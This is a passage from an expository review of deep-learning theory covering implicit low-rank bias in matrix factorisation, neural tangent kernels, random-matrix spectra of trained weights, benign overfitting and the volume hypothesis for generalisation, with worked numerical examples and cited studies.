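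The matrices that gradient descent found also had a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), even with 25 measurements, which were too few to recover the hidden matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the step size and the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient descent on full-sized factors converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order. The two-weight example is a special case because its measurement matrices are diagonal, and diagonal matrices commute.

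The conjecture would have fitted well with the norm-based bounds of the same period, because it implied that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, and theorists already had guarantees for matrices whose nuclear norm is small. But researchers later found cases in which minimising the nuclear norm conflicts with minimising rank.

### Why large singular values grow first

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied products of more than two matrices. They tested how well factorisations of different depths filled in the missing entries of random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Every depth recovered the matrix when many entries were known, but three or four factors did much better than two when few were.

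The nuclear-norm conjecture does not predict this difference. Arora and colleagues showed that the proof for commuting measurements extends to any depth, which suggests that depth should make no difference. They also found that, with few observed entries, gradient descent on the factorisations reached solutions with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The difference was larger for three factors than for two.

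To explain the effect of depth, they derived an equation for the growth of each singular value of the product. It describes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For L factors,

dσᵣ/dt = L · σᵣ²⁻²ᐟᴸ · gᵣ,

where t is training time and gᵣ is the rate at which the loss falls as σᵣ increases. The equation requires the factors to start out balanced, meaning that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Small random weights satisfy this approximately.

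The exponent on σᵣ comes from the product rule. If the factors are single numbers, all equal to a, then σ = aᴸ, and a small change in one factor changes σ by aᴸ⁻¹ times as much. Gradient flow moves each factor at a speed of aᴸ⁻¹ · g, so each contributes a²ᴸ⁻² · g to the growth rate of σ. Adding the L contributions and replacing a with σ¹ᐟᴸ gives the equation.

With one factor, the power is zero and a singular value's size has no effect on its growth rate. With two, the rate is proportional to the singular value. If two singular values of 0.1 and 0.001 have the same gᵣ, the larger grows 100 times faster at depth two, about 460 times faster at depth three and 1,000 times faster at depth four. A singular value that becomes larger than the others early therefore stays larger, and small ones remain small for a long time.

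For a fully observed symmetric matrix and two factors, the equation has an exact solution, which Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) give in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. Let the loss be half the squared distance to the target matrix. A singular value with target μ that starts at α then follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ), so σ(t) = αμ / ( α + (μ − α) · exp(−2μt) ).

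It reaches half its target μ at t = ln((μ − α)/α) / (2μ), where α is its starting value. With α = 0.001, this is about t = 1.0 for a target of 4 and t = 3.5 for a target of 1.

| Time | Singular value with target 4 | Singular value with target 1 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

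If training stops at t = 2, the learned matrix is nearly rank one, although its exact rank is 2 throughout. Without factorisation, both singular values would reach half their targets at the same time, about t = 0.7, and the matrix would never be nearly rank one.

In this example, longer training brings both singular values to their targets because the data determine the whole matrix. When many entries are missing, the large singular values may be enough to fit the observed entries. If they are, the loss is zero, the gradient vanishes, and the small singular values stop growing. Gradient descent therefore tends to stop at a low-rank solution if one exists.

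### Rank can fall while every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem in which a small norm and a low rank require opposite solutions. It is a 2 by 2 matrix with one missing entry, x:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is −1 for every x, so every completion has rank 2 and the singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, the nuclear norm is at its minimum of 2, and the effective rank is 2. At x = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.099, and the effective rank is 1.06. At x = 100 the effective rank is 1.001 and the condition number is about 10,000. The effective rank approaches 1 only as x goes to infinity, which makes every norm grow without limit.

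Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow on two or more balanced factors sends the top-left entry x to infinity if the product starts with a positive determinant and the loss goes to zero. The proof relies on the fact that the determinant of the product cannot change sign during training. Every exact solution has a determinant of −1, so training from a positive start can never reach one. Suppose training has fitted the two entries equal to 1, and the bottom-right entry, whose target is 0, is at 0.01. The determinant is then 0.01x − 1, which is positive only if x is above 100. When the bottom-right entry falls to 0.001, x must be above 1,000. As the loss goes to zero, every norm therefore goes to infinity and the effective rank falls to 1.

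For many common distributions of random initial weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. If the observed entry is a small non-zero number instead of exactly zero, the norms stay finite but can still be far above their minimum.

Li and colleagues refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with a problem that has an exact low-rank solution. The task is to complete a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix from three observed entries, equal to 1, 100 and 100, and their mirror images. One completion has rank 2 and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002, because it fills some of the missing entries with 10,000. Gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to the rank-1 completion.

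Li and colleagues explain these results with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. It begins with a matrix of rank one and adjusts it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. If the loss is not yet at its minimum, the algorithm adds a small component in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which allows the matrix to have rank two, and resumes gradient descent. It repeats these steps, raising the rank by one each time, until it reaches a minimum.

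Ordinary gradient descent on full-sized factors follows nearly the same path if the weights start close enough to zero. Near zero, the loss is almost a linear function of the matrix, so each direction grows exponentially at its own rate. By the time any direction is large enough to matter, the fastest-growing one is much larger than the others, and the matrix is nearly rank one. Training then slows near the best rank-one matrix. If that matrix doesn't minimise the loss, the fastest-growing remaining direction eventually becomes large too, and the process repeats at rank two. In experiments on a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

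Li and colleagues proved the equivalence for the rank-one stage under mild conditions. For later stages, they assume that training approaches each stopping point from a suitable direction, which they expect to be typical but did not prove. Greedy search doesn't guarantee the lowest possible rank, which is computationally hard to find in the worst case. Razin and Cohen describe gradient descent as searching for low rank locally.

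In the recovery experiments, a preference for low rank helps because the hidden matrix has low rank. A random 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 has only 975 free parameters, so a method that tends towards low rank can recover it from a few thousand entries. If the hidden matrix had 100 equal singular values, the same tendency would not help. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, treat good generalisation by gradient descent as established for the low-rank problem, and ask whether other ways of fitting the data would generalise as well.

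### The need for small initial weights

Most of these results describe a limit in which the initial weights shrink to zero. In the example with targets 4 and 1, smaller initial singular values bring the matrix closer to rank one during training. If both singular values start at 0.1, then when the one with target 4 reaches 99% of its target, the other is 0.47, almost half its target. If both start at 0.001, the other is 0.024 at that point, and if both start at 0.000001, it is 0.00014.

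The effect is weaker when the targets are close together. At depth two, the leftover second singular value shrinks roughly in proportion to α raised to the power 1 − μ₂/μ₁, where α is the starting value and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest targets. For targets 4 and 1, the power is 0.75, so making α 1,000 times smaller reduces the leftover value by a factor of about 180. For targets 4 and 3.6, the power is 0.1, and the same change only halves it.

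Li and colleagues proved that at depth three or more the leftover in the rank-one stage is at most proportional to α, whatever the ratio of the targets. Their proof assumes that training starts from a multiple of the identity matrix and that a rank-one solution exists. Going beyond depth three brings little improvement. The result agrees with Arora and colleagues' experiments, where smaller initial weights lowered the effective rank at depth two but made no visible difference at depth three. However, the deeper factorisation learns more slowly at first. At depth three, a starting point 1,000 times smaller makes the initial slow phase about ten times longer, while at depth two this phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

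The weights of practical networks don't normally start this close to zero. A layer of width 512 with standard random weights has a largest singular value of about 2, which is comparable to the targets in the example. Arora and colleagues suspect that depth two could match depth three only with initial weights far smaller than usual. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes near-zero initial weights as one of the impractical assumptions in this kind of theory.

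### The rank of the map and the rank of the layers

The matrix-factorisation results are about the product of the weight matrices, which maps the network's input to its output, while the dispute over high-rank networks is about the individual weight matrices. The product can have very different singular values from the individual matrices.

In a balanced linear network with L square layers, all the layers have the same singular values, each the Lth root of the corresponding singular value of the product. The table shows this for the nearly rank-one matrix at t = 2 in the earlier example, as a single matrix and as a product of two or ten balanced layers.

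| Matrix | Singular values | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 4.00 and 0.052 | 77 | 1.07 |
| Each of 2 layers | 2.00 and 0.23 | 8.8 | 1.39 |
| Each of 10 layers | 1.15 and 0.74 | 1.5 | 1.95 |

With ten layers, every weight matrix is well conditioned and has an effective rank close to 2, yet the whole network computes a nearly rank-one map. Evidence that gradient descent finds low-rank maps is therefore not evidence that the layers have low rank, and well-conditioned layers can produce a poorly conditioned map. The map's determinant is still the product of the layers' determinants, which in this example is about 0.21 at every depth.

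In a linear network, a low-rank layer guarantees a low-rank map, because a product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. A linear network with a single output always computes a map of rank at most one, and training can make its layers low-rank too. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, cite results by Ji and Telgarsky showing that gradient flow on such networks, with standard classification losses, converges to layers that all have rank one.

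The function a non-linear network computes is not a matrix, so its rank has to be defined another way. Razin and Cohen used tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Factorising a tensor corresponds to training a type of non-linear convolutional network, and in their experiments gradient descent again tended to find solutions of low tensor rank. They suggested that suitable notions of rank for the functions modern networks compute may be key to explaining generalisation. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also argues for interpreting the implicit regularisation as a tendency towards low rank. This hypothesis is compatible with full-rank, well-conditioned weight matrices.

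### When ReLU networks have low-rank layers

Timor and colleagues studied the rank of the weight matrices themselves in ReLU networks. They began with a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The training set contains two input unit vectors, strictly between 90 and 180 degrees apart, whose targets are unit vectors that lie along different lines.

Timor and colleagues proved that if gradient flow from small weights fits these data exactly, the first layer has rank 2, even though a rank-1 layer can also fit them. If the weight vectors of the two hidden units point in opposite directions, each unit can respond to one input and ignore the other, and the second layer can then produce any targets.

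The ReLU causes this, because a hidden unit that outputs zero for an input receives no gradient from that input. Suppose each unit responds from the start to a different one of the two inputs. Each weight vector then moves only along its own input, and if it started very small, it ends up almost parallel to it. The two weight vectors would be opposite only if the inputs were 180 degrees apart. The stable rank of the first layer is about 1.33 at 120 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees.

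This favourable start has a probability between one eighth and one half, depending on the angle, so the theorem does not show how often training ends far from low rank. Timor and colleagues therefore trained networks on inputs about 90.6 degrees apart, with initial weight vectors of length 0.0001. Of 288 runs, 79 reached negligible loss. The weight matrices in all 79 had rank 2, and none had a stable rank close to 1. The example rules out a general law that gradient descent minimises the rank of ReLU layers, even from very small weights. It is weak evidence about large networks, because it uses only two hidden units and two training examples.

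For deep networks, Timor and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. Suppose a ReLU network with k layers, none with a Frobenius norm above B, fits a set of positive targets. Now consider a deeper network with K layers, at least as wide, and choose the weights with the smallest total norm that fit the same data. If some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, then

average over layers of (spectral norm ÷ Frobenius norm) ≥ (1/B)ᵏᐟᴷ.

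This ratio is one over the square root of the stable rank, so it is 1 for a rank-one matrix. For k = 3 and B = 5, the lower limit is 0.45 at six layers, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 5, and 0.85 at 30 layers, which corresponds to about 1.4.

The proof extends the shallow network with layers of width one and spreads the scaling evenly over all the layers. The resulting deep network fits the data with a Frobenius norm of at most Bᵏᐟᴷ per layer, which approaches 1 as K grows. The layers' spectral norms must average at least 1, because otherwise the network would shrink an input of length 1 too much to reach its target. The spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, so in a very deep network the two are nearly equal on average, and most layers are close to rank one.

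Because the result is an average, individual layers can be exceptions. In a 30-layer network with a limit of 0.85, four layers could have an arbitrarily high stable rank if the other 26 had rank one. A deep network could therefore rely mostly on a few high-rank layers and still satisfy the theorem.

It also applies only to weights with the smallest possible total norm, and nobody has shown that gradient flow on the squared error finds such weights in ReLU networks. Weight decay pushes training towards them, and *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) reports that low-rank layers did not appear without weight decay.

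For classification with the logistic loss, the link to gradient flow is closer. As the loss goes to zero, the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest-norm weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. However, the theorem covers only the best solution to this problem, and a stationary point may not be the best. Even for the best solution, the bound on the average ratio approaches 1/√2 instead of 1 as the depth grows, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 2.

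## 2017 to 2022: very wide networks, which keep most of their random high-rank weights

Practical networks start from sizeable random weights, and training hardly changes these weights when the network is very wide. Most results on low rank instead assume that the weights start near zero.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed the outputs of a network during training instead of its weights. Suppose gradient descent takes a small step to correct the output at a training input x′. The step changes weights that every input shares, so it also shifts the output at any other input x. The shift is proportional to

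K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the weights w. This function K is the neural tangent kernel. For the squared error and very small steps, the output at x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their targets yᵢ.

K normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that depends only on the depth, the non-linear function φ and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, K stays constant throughout training, and the network becomes a kernel method. It predicts from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, and the labels don't affect how similarity is measured.

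Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described the same limit in terms of the weights. Near its starting point, a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights. Gradient descent on the squared error therefore ends at the exact fit nearest to the initial weights, much as gradient descent from zero in linear regression finds the solution with the smallest norm. They report excellent agreement between real networks and their linear versions at practical widths. Goldblum and colleagues also tested this agreement in 2020.

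### How far the weights move

If a hidden layer has an m by m weight matrix whose entries have variance 1/m, the matrix's Frobenius norm is about √m, because its m² squared entries average 1/m and so add up to about m.

The size of the gradient determines how far training moves this matrix. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) explain in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that the gradient for a single example is a rank-one matrix, the product of the layer's input and a vector of derivatives passed back from the layers above. The input has m entries of order one, so its length is about √m. In a random network, the vector of derivatives of the final output with respect to this layer's outputs has length about 1. Moving the weights a distance r along the gradient therefore changes the final output by about r√m, so changing it by 1 takes a distance of only about 1/√m.

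| Square layer | Width m | Width 512 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at the start | √m | 22.6 | 100 |
| Largest singular value at the start | about 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance that changes the output by 1 | about 1/√m | 0.044 | 0.01 |

Fitting many examples multiplies the distance the weights move by a factor that depends on the data but not on the width. No singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of the change in the matrix, so at large widths all the singular values stay close to their initial values. The smallest ones, at about 1/m, are below this limit, so the condition number may still change, but the matrix almost certainly keeps its full rank.

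Jacot and colleagues proved that, for inputs on a sphere and any φ that is not a polynomial, the limiting kernel is positive definite, so the network can fit any labels. The same wide network can therefore learn true labels or memorise random ones, and in both cases it ends with full-rank weights and nearly the same singular values. So neither exact rank nor the spectrum as a whole can explain why one run generalises and the other doesn't.

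The kernel and the labels determine the test error. The kernel has principal components, which are patterns of outputs across the inputs, each with an eigenvalue λ. During training, the error along a component shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). At t = 5, only 0.7% of the error remains along a component with an eigenvalue of 1, but 95% remains along one with an eigenvalue of 0.01. The network quickly learns a target function that lies mostly along components with large eigenvalues, and it needs few examples to predict that function well. Random labels spread over all the components, including those with small eigenvalues. Fitting a pattern whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller requires the weights to move ten times as far, so the distance from the initial weights can distinguish memorising from learning, while the singular values of the final weights barely reflect the difference.

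### When networks learn features

In the kernel limit, each hidden unit's outputs hardly change during training. Yang and colleagues define feature learning as a change in the hidden outputs that doesn't vanish as the network widens, and cite evidence that many tasks need it for the best performance. They show that feature learning in a square layer requires updates whose spectral norm stays roughly constant as the network widens, whereas in the kernel limit the updates shrink.

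A rank-one update with a singular value of 1 has half the spectral norm of the initial matrix but, at width 512, less than a twentieth of its Frobenius norm, which is 22.6. The update can substantially change the layer's response to one kind of input and leave almost every other direction unchanged.

We can see how this affects the measures of rank by adding a rank-one matrix with singular value 5, unrelated to the initial weights, to a random layer of width 512. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, an added singular value s above 1 produces a separate large singular value at s + 1/s, here 5.2, while the rest keep nearly their original distribution.

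| Matrix | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 512 | 412 | 128 | 2 |
| Initial weights plus learned part | 512 | 409 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Learned part alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The trained matrix has full rank, although training has added only one direction. Effective rank barely changes, while stable rank falls by more than a factor of six. The determinant of the random matrix is of the order of 10⁻¹¹¹, and the learned part typically changes it by a factor of about five, so the determinant also mostly reflects the initial weights. If the added singular value is below 1, no separate singular value appears in the spectrum of the full matrix, so the learned part cannot be seen there.

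### Random-matrix measurements of trained networks

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) looked for this structure in trained networks. Their main example has three hidden layers of 512 units and reaches 100% training accuracy and about 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained it without weight decay, which would have shrunk the random part.

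In the second hidden layer, most of the singular values still followed the distribution expected of a random matrix, with parameters close to those at initialisation, but a few larger ones had appeared. Thamm and colleagues also examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, very small gaps are rare, and the gaps follow a known distribution once corrected for the average spacing. The gaps in the trained layer fitted this distribution, and a statistical test found no significant departure from it (p = 0.40). The entries of most singular vectors also looked like independent Gaussian draws. Only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values clearly departed from randomness.

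Thamm and colleagues found random spacings in every layer they tested, including the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG networks trained on ImageNet. The results for singular vectors were less consistent. In one convolutional layer, the vectors belonging to the smallest singular values also departed from randomness, although the matrix was small and the evidence weaker. Thamm and colleagues acknowledge that a network that perfectly copied another network with random weights would pass all their tests for randomness, even though all its weights were learned.

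They then varied how far the weights moved by rescaling the network's output during training. The network whose weights moved least kept an almost unchanged spectrum in the second hidden layer and reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the standard network. A third network, whose weights moved further than the standard network's and acquired more large singular values, reached 52.7%. Three standard runs with different random seeds ranged from 54.7% to 55.2%, so the differences are probably not due to chance. Accuracy rose and then fell as the spectrum gained more learned structure.

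Thamm and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from the final ones in the network whose weights changed least during training. The difference also had a random bulk, along with a few large singular values whose singular vectors were not random. Replacing the trained second hidden layer with its initial weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something useful, even though this was not visible in the spectrum of its full weight matrix.

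Trained weight matrices are high-rank because they still contain the random matrix they started from, but training adds a mostly low-rank change, at least in these image classifiers. A high rank after training is therefore weak evidence that the network needed a high rank to learn the task. The random part may still be useful, since the later layers receive their inputs through it.

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of training and architecture. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 synthetic examples, changing only the optimiser and learning rate.

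| Training | Singular values after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent, rate 5 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, rate 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, rate 22 | bulk plus one large value | 0.238 |
| Adam, rate 0.092 | many large values | 0.211 |
| Linear version of the initial network | not applicable | 0.319 |

The two networks that kept their random spectra did worst. With the large learning rate, the new strong direction lined up with the direction that determined the labels, so it represented a real feature of the data. But Wang and colleagues say their experiments rule out a causal link between many large singular values and good generalisation.

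### Why the learned part has few directions

Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, showed why a single gradient step is nearly low-rank. In a two-layer network with one output, each training example moves a hidden unit's weights along that example's input. The size of the move is proportional to the product of the example's error, the unit's output weight and the slope of the activation function φ at that unit. If φ were linear, its slope would be constant and every unit's weights would move along the same vector, the sum of the inputs weighted by their errors, so the gradient would have rank exactly one.

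For a non-linear φ, Sonthalia and colleagues split each slope into its average and a deviation. The averages again give a rank-one matrix. If the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others, the deviations add a second rank-one term that follows this direction. Otherwise, they mostly act like small noise. For smooth φ, the second term can become important once the standard deviation along the dominant direction grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of examples. The ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, weakens the first term relative to the second.

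The result holds both for the scaling that leads to the kernel limit and for one that allows feature learning, so the gradient's low rank is not special to networks that learn features. The theorems do not show that the total change after training has low rank, because thousands of steps can each add a different direction. Thamm and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence, and the change they measured was not purely low-rank.

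### Directions that the data never touch

If most of the initial weights survive training, they can also affect predictions on new inputs. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated this effect for a linear model, the student, that learns from noisy labels produced by another linear model, the teacher. They split the weights into independent directions, given by the correlations among the training inputs. After training for time t, the average squared error along a direction is

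(T + I) · e^(−2λt) + (N/λ) · (1 − e^(−λt))²,

where λ is the variation of the training inputs along that direction, and T, I and N are the variances of the teacher's weights, the student's initial weights and the label noise.

If λ is zero, no training input has any component along the direction, so the student keeps its initial weight there throughout training. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. If λ is small but not zero, the first term falls slowly and the second eventually grows to N/λ, so the student amplifies the noise in the labels.

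With twice as many weights as examples, training can't change the weights in half the directions. Suppose T = 1 and N = 0.01. A student that starts from zero can reach a test error of about 0.51. If its initial weights are as large as the teacher's, the best it can reach is about 1.01, no better than always predicting zero. The leftover random weights increase the error here, which is why Advani and Saxe insist on small initial weights.

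Extra width has a second, helpful effect, which is to limit how much noise can be amplified. In units where each input has length about one, the smallest non-zero λ is (1 − √(P/W))² for P examples and W weights, and the largest possible amplification is 1/λ. When the numbers of weights and examples are equal, the formula gives zero and the amplification is unlimited. With twice as many weights as examples, λ is 0.086 and the limit is about 12. With ten times as many, λ is 0.47 and the limit is about 2. Test error therefore peaks where the two numbers are equal, much as it does in double descent. The matrix that becomes better conditioned contains the training inputs, not the weights.

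Advani and Saxe found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with a random, untrained first layer and trainable output weights. They trained student networks with up to 16,326 hidden units on 300 noisy examples from a teacher network with 30. With optimal early stopping, the widest student did best. After very long training on labels with as much noise as signal, the best width was only about 60. With ten times more signal than noise, the widest student did best even without early stopping. The random first layer did no harm because the output weights started small. A network can therefore keep random high-rank weights in its hidden layers as long as they do not add large random values to its predictions.

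They also trained both layers, and tested networks on handwritten sevens and nines. Larger networks again did better if training stopped in time.

### Extra width can help or hurt

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, studied a non-linear teacher with M hidden units and a student with K. They trained their students on each example only once, with no fixed training set to fit, so over-parameterised here means that the student has more hidden units than the teacher.

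When only the first layer learns and all output weights equal 1, the final error of a student with a sigmoid-shaped φ is approximately

(ησ²/2π) · (K − M + M/√3),

where η is a small learning rate and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The M/√3 term comes from the units that copy the teacher's units. Each extra unit has nothing to copy, but it still picks up noise and adds to the error. When both layers learn, several student units can copy the same teacher unit and share its output weight. Their average is less noisy than any one of them. For a teacher with one unit, the error is then proportional to 1/K.

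When the teacher has one hidden unit, widening the student from one hidden unit to four multiplies the error by about 6.2 if only the first layer is trained, but divides it by four if both layers are trained. For ReLU and linear students with both layers trained, the error does not change as width increases.

The number of strong directions in the weights doesn't explain the difference. With two teacher units and both layers trained, a student with five units had weight vectors close to two directions. In an earlier paper, *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), Goldt and colleagues trained only the first layer of a three-unit student, also with two teacher units. Two of the student's units copied the teacher and the third shrank almost to zero, again leaving two strong directions. Yet extra student units lower the error in the first case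 and raise it in the second.

The harm from extra units also depends on the amount of data. In the earlier paper, Goldt and colleagues repeatedly trained non-linear students on only 3,136 examples from a four-unit teacher. The best students had more than four units, even though the researchers trained only the first layer.

### Hiding noise in many weak directions

In Advani and Saxe's linear model, extra directions can reduce the damage from fitting noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out exactly when the shortest weight vector that fits noisy labels perfectly still predicts almost as well as possible. This depends on the eigenvalues of the data covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions.

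Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. The inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1, which carry the signal, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, so the solution can fit one unit of noise in an example's label by adding a tenth of that example's weak part to the weights. A new input has a different weak part, almost perpendicular to the first. The dot product of the two is typically about 0.03, so the added weights change the new prediction by about 0.003. The effects of noise in 1,000 examples have random signs, so they add up to only about 0.1, or a squared error of 0.01, when the noise variance is 1.

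The general result, which holds up to constant factors, is that fitting the noise adds

σ² · ( k/n + n/R ), with R = (sum of the weak eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of their squares),

to the expected error. Here σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and k is the number of strong directions. To find k, one removes the largest eigenvalues one by one until the sum of the rest, divided by the largest of them, is at least a fixed multiple of n. In the example, k is 10 and R is 100,000, so the added error is 0.01 + 0.01, or 2% of the noise variance. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating ten coefficients from noisy data.

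R equals the number of weak eigenvalues when they are all equal. If a few of them are much larger than the rest, R is smaller and the noise harms generalisation more. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) describes the equal case as spreading the cost of overfitting evenly over many directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues call R an effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) identifies R as a version of stable rank that leaves out the largest eigenvalues.

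Even with many weak directions, the solution may fail to recover the signal unless the total variance is small compared with n times the largest eigenvalue. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, having many weak directions conflicts with keeping the total variance small, and only a narrow range of eigenvalue patterns satisfies both requirements. In a finite space with many more dimensions than examples, a small amount of equal variance in every direction can be enough to satisfy both.

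This argument is for high rank in the data. The model has a single output, so its weight matrix is one row and its rank is at most one. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to very wide neural networks. In the kernel limit, a network is linear in its weights, and the inputs to that linear model are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to those weights. Their covariance can have the slowly decreasing eigenvalues that benign overfitting needs, but the proof requires inputs built from independent random components, and these derivatives do not have that form. Bartlett, Long and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks as an open problem.

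## 2018 to 2025: whether good generalisation needs gradient descent at all

Suppose we set a network's weights at random, check whether it labels every training example correctly, and start again if it doesn't. The first network to pass is a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the data. According to the volume hypothesis, this network will usually generalise because, among the settings that fit, those that generalise take up far more of the weight space than those that don't. If so, gradient descent would succeed because good solutions are the easiest to find, and its bias towards low rank or small norms would matter little.

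Weight settings that generalise well can be rare overall and still make up most of the settings that fit the training data. A network with true error rate E has probability (1 − E)ⁿ of labelling all n independent examples correctly. If 1% of random settings have an error rate of 5% and the rest are right half the time, the bad settings make up 80% of those that fit five examples, 14% of those that fit ten, and 0.03% of those that fit 20. If only one setting in 10⁵⁰ were good, with the same error rates, good and bad settings would be equally common among those that fit about 180 examples.

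Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, turned this calculation into a theorem. The average volume of bad solutions across training sets shrinks exponentially relative to the average volume of all solutions. The rate depends on how error rates are distributed among random weights, not directly on the number of weights. Applying the result to the expected share of bad solutions for a single training set also requires that this share does not tend to be smaller when the data are easier to fit.

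### Random weights mostly give simple functions

The hypothesis requires random weights to produce useful functions often enough. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that they do. Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to map those inputs to an output, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

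In fact some functions appeared very often. The r-th most common had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), which gives the most common one about 1.1% of all draws. The common functions were simple, in the sense that their lists of outputs compressed well and short logical formulas could express them. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

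where K(f) is the approximate length of the shortest description of f, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound doesn't prove that a network favours some functions over others, only that any such bias is towards simple ones. It also suggests that the probabilities should change little as a network gains weights, which would explain why extra width does no harm.

They then derived a limit on test error from P, the probability that random weights reproduce all n training labels. For a network drawn at random from those that fit, with probability at least 1 − δ,

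−ln(1 − average test error) ≤ ( ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

This is close to the description-length bound in Wilson's argument, with random weights supplying the probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P from the theory of infinitely wide networks. With 10,000 images sorted into two classes, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% and a bound of 13.4% on MNIST digits, and an error of 32.0% and a bound of 48.5% on CIFAR-10. These bounds correspond to a P of about 10⁻⁶²⁰ for MNIST and 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰ for CIFAR-10, while coin tosses would reproduce the labels with probability 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. When the researchers gave some images false labels, the bound rose with the error, so the bound distinguishes learning from memorising.

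Applying the bound to trained networks requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples the weights that fit the data almost uniformly. In the small network, two variants of SGD found functions with probabilities close to those expected from random sampling. Plain SGD never fitted the data in this test.

### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test is to train networks without gradient descent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training an image network called VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two that use no gradients. Every version generalised far better than a linear model. But a search without gradients may still be more likely to find some solutions than others.

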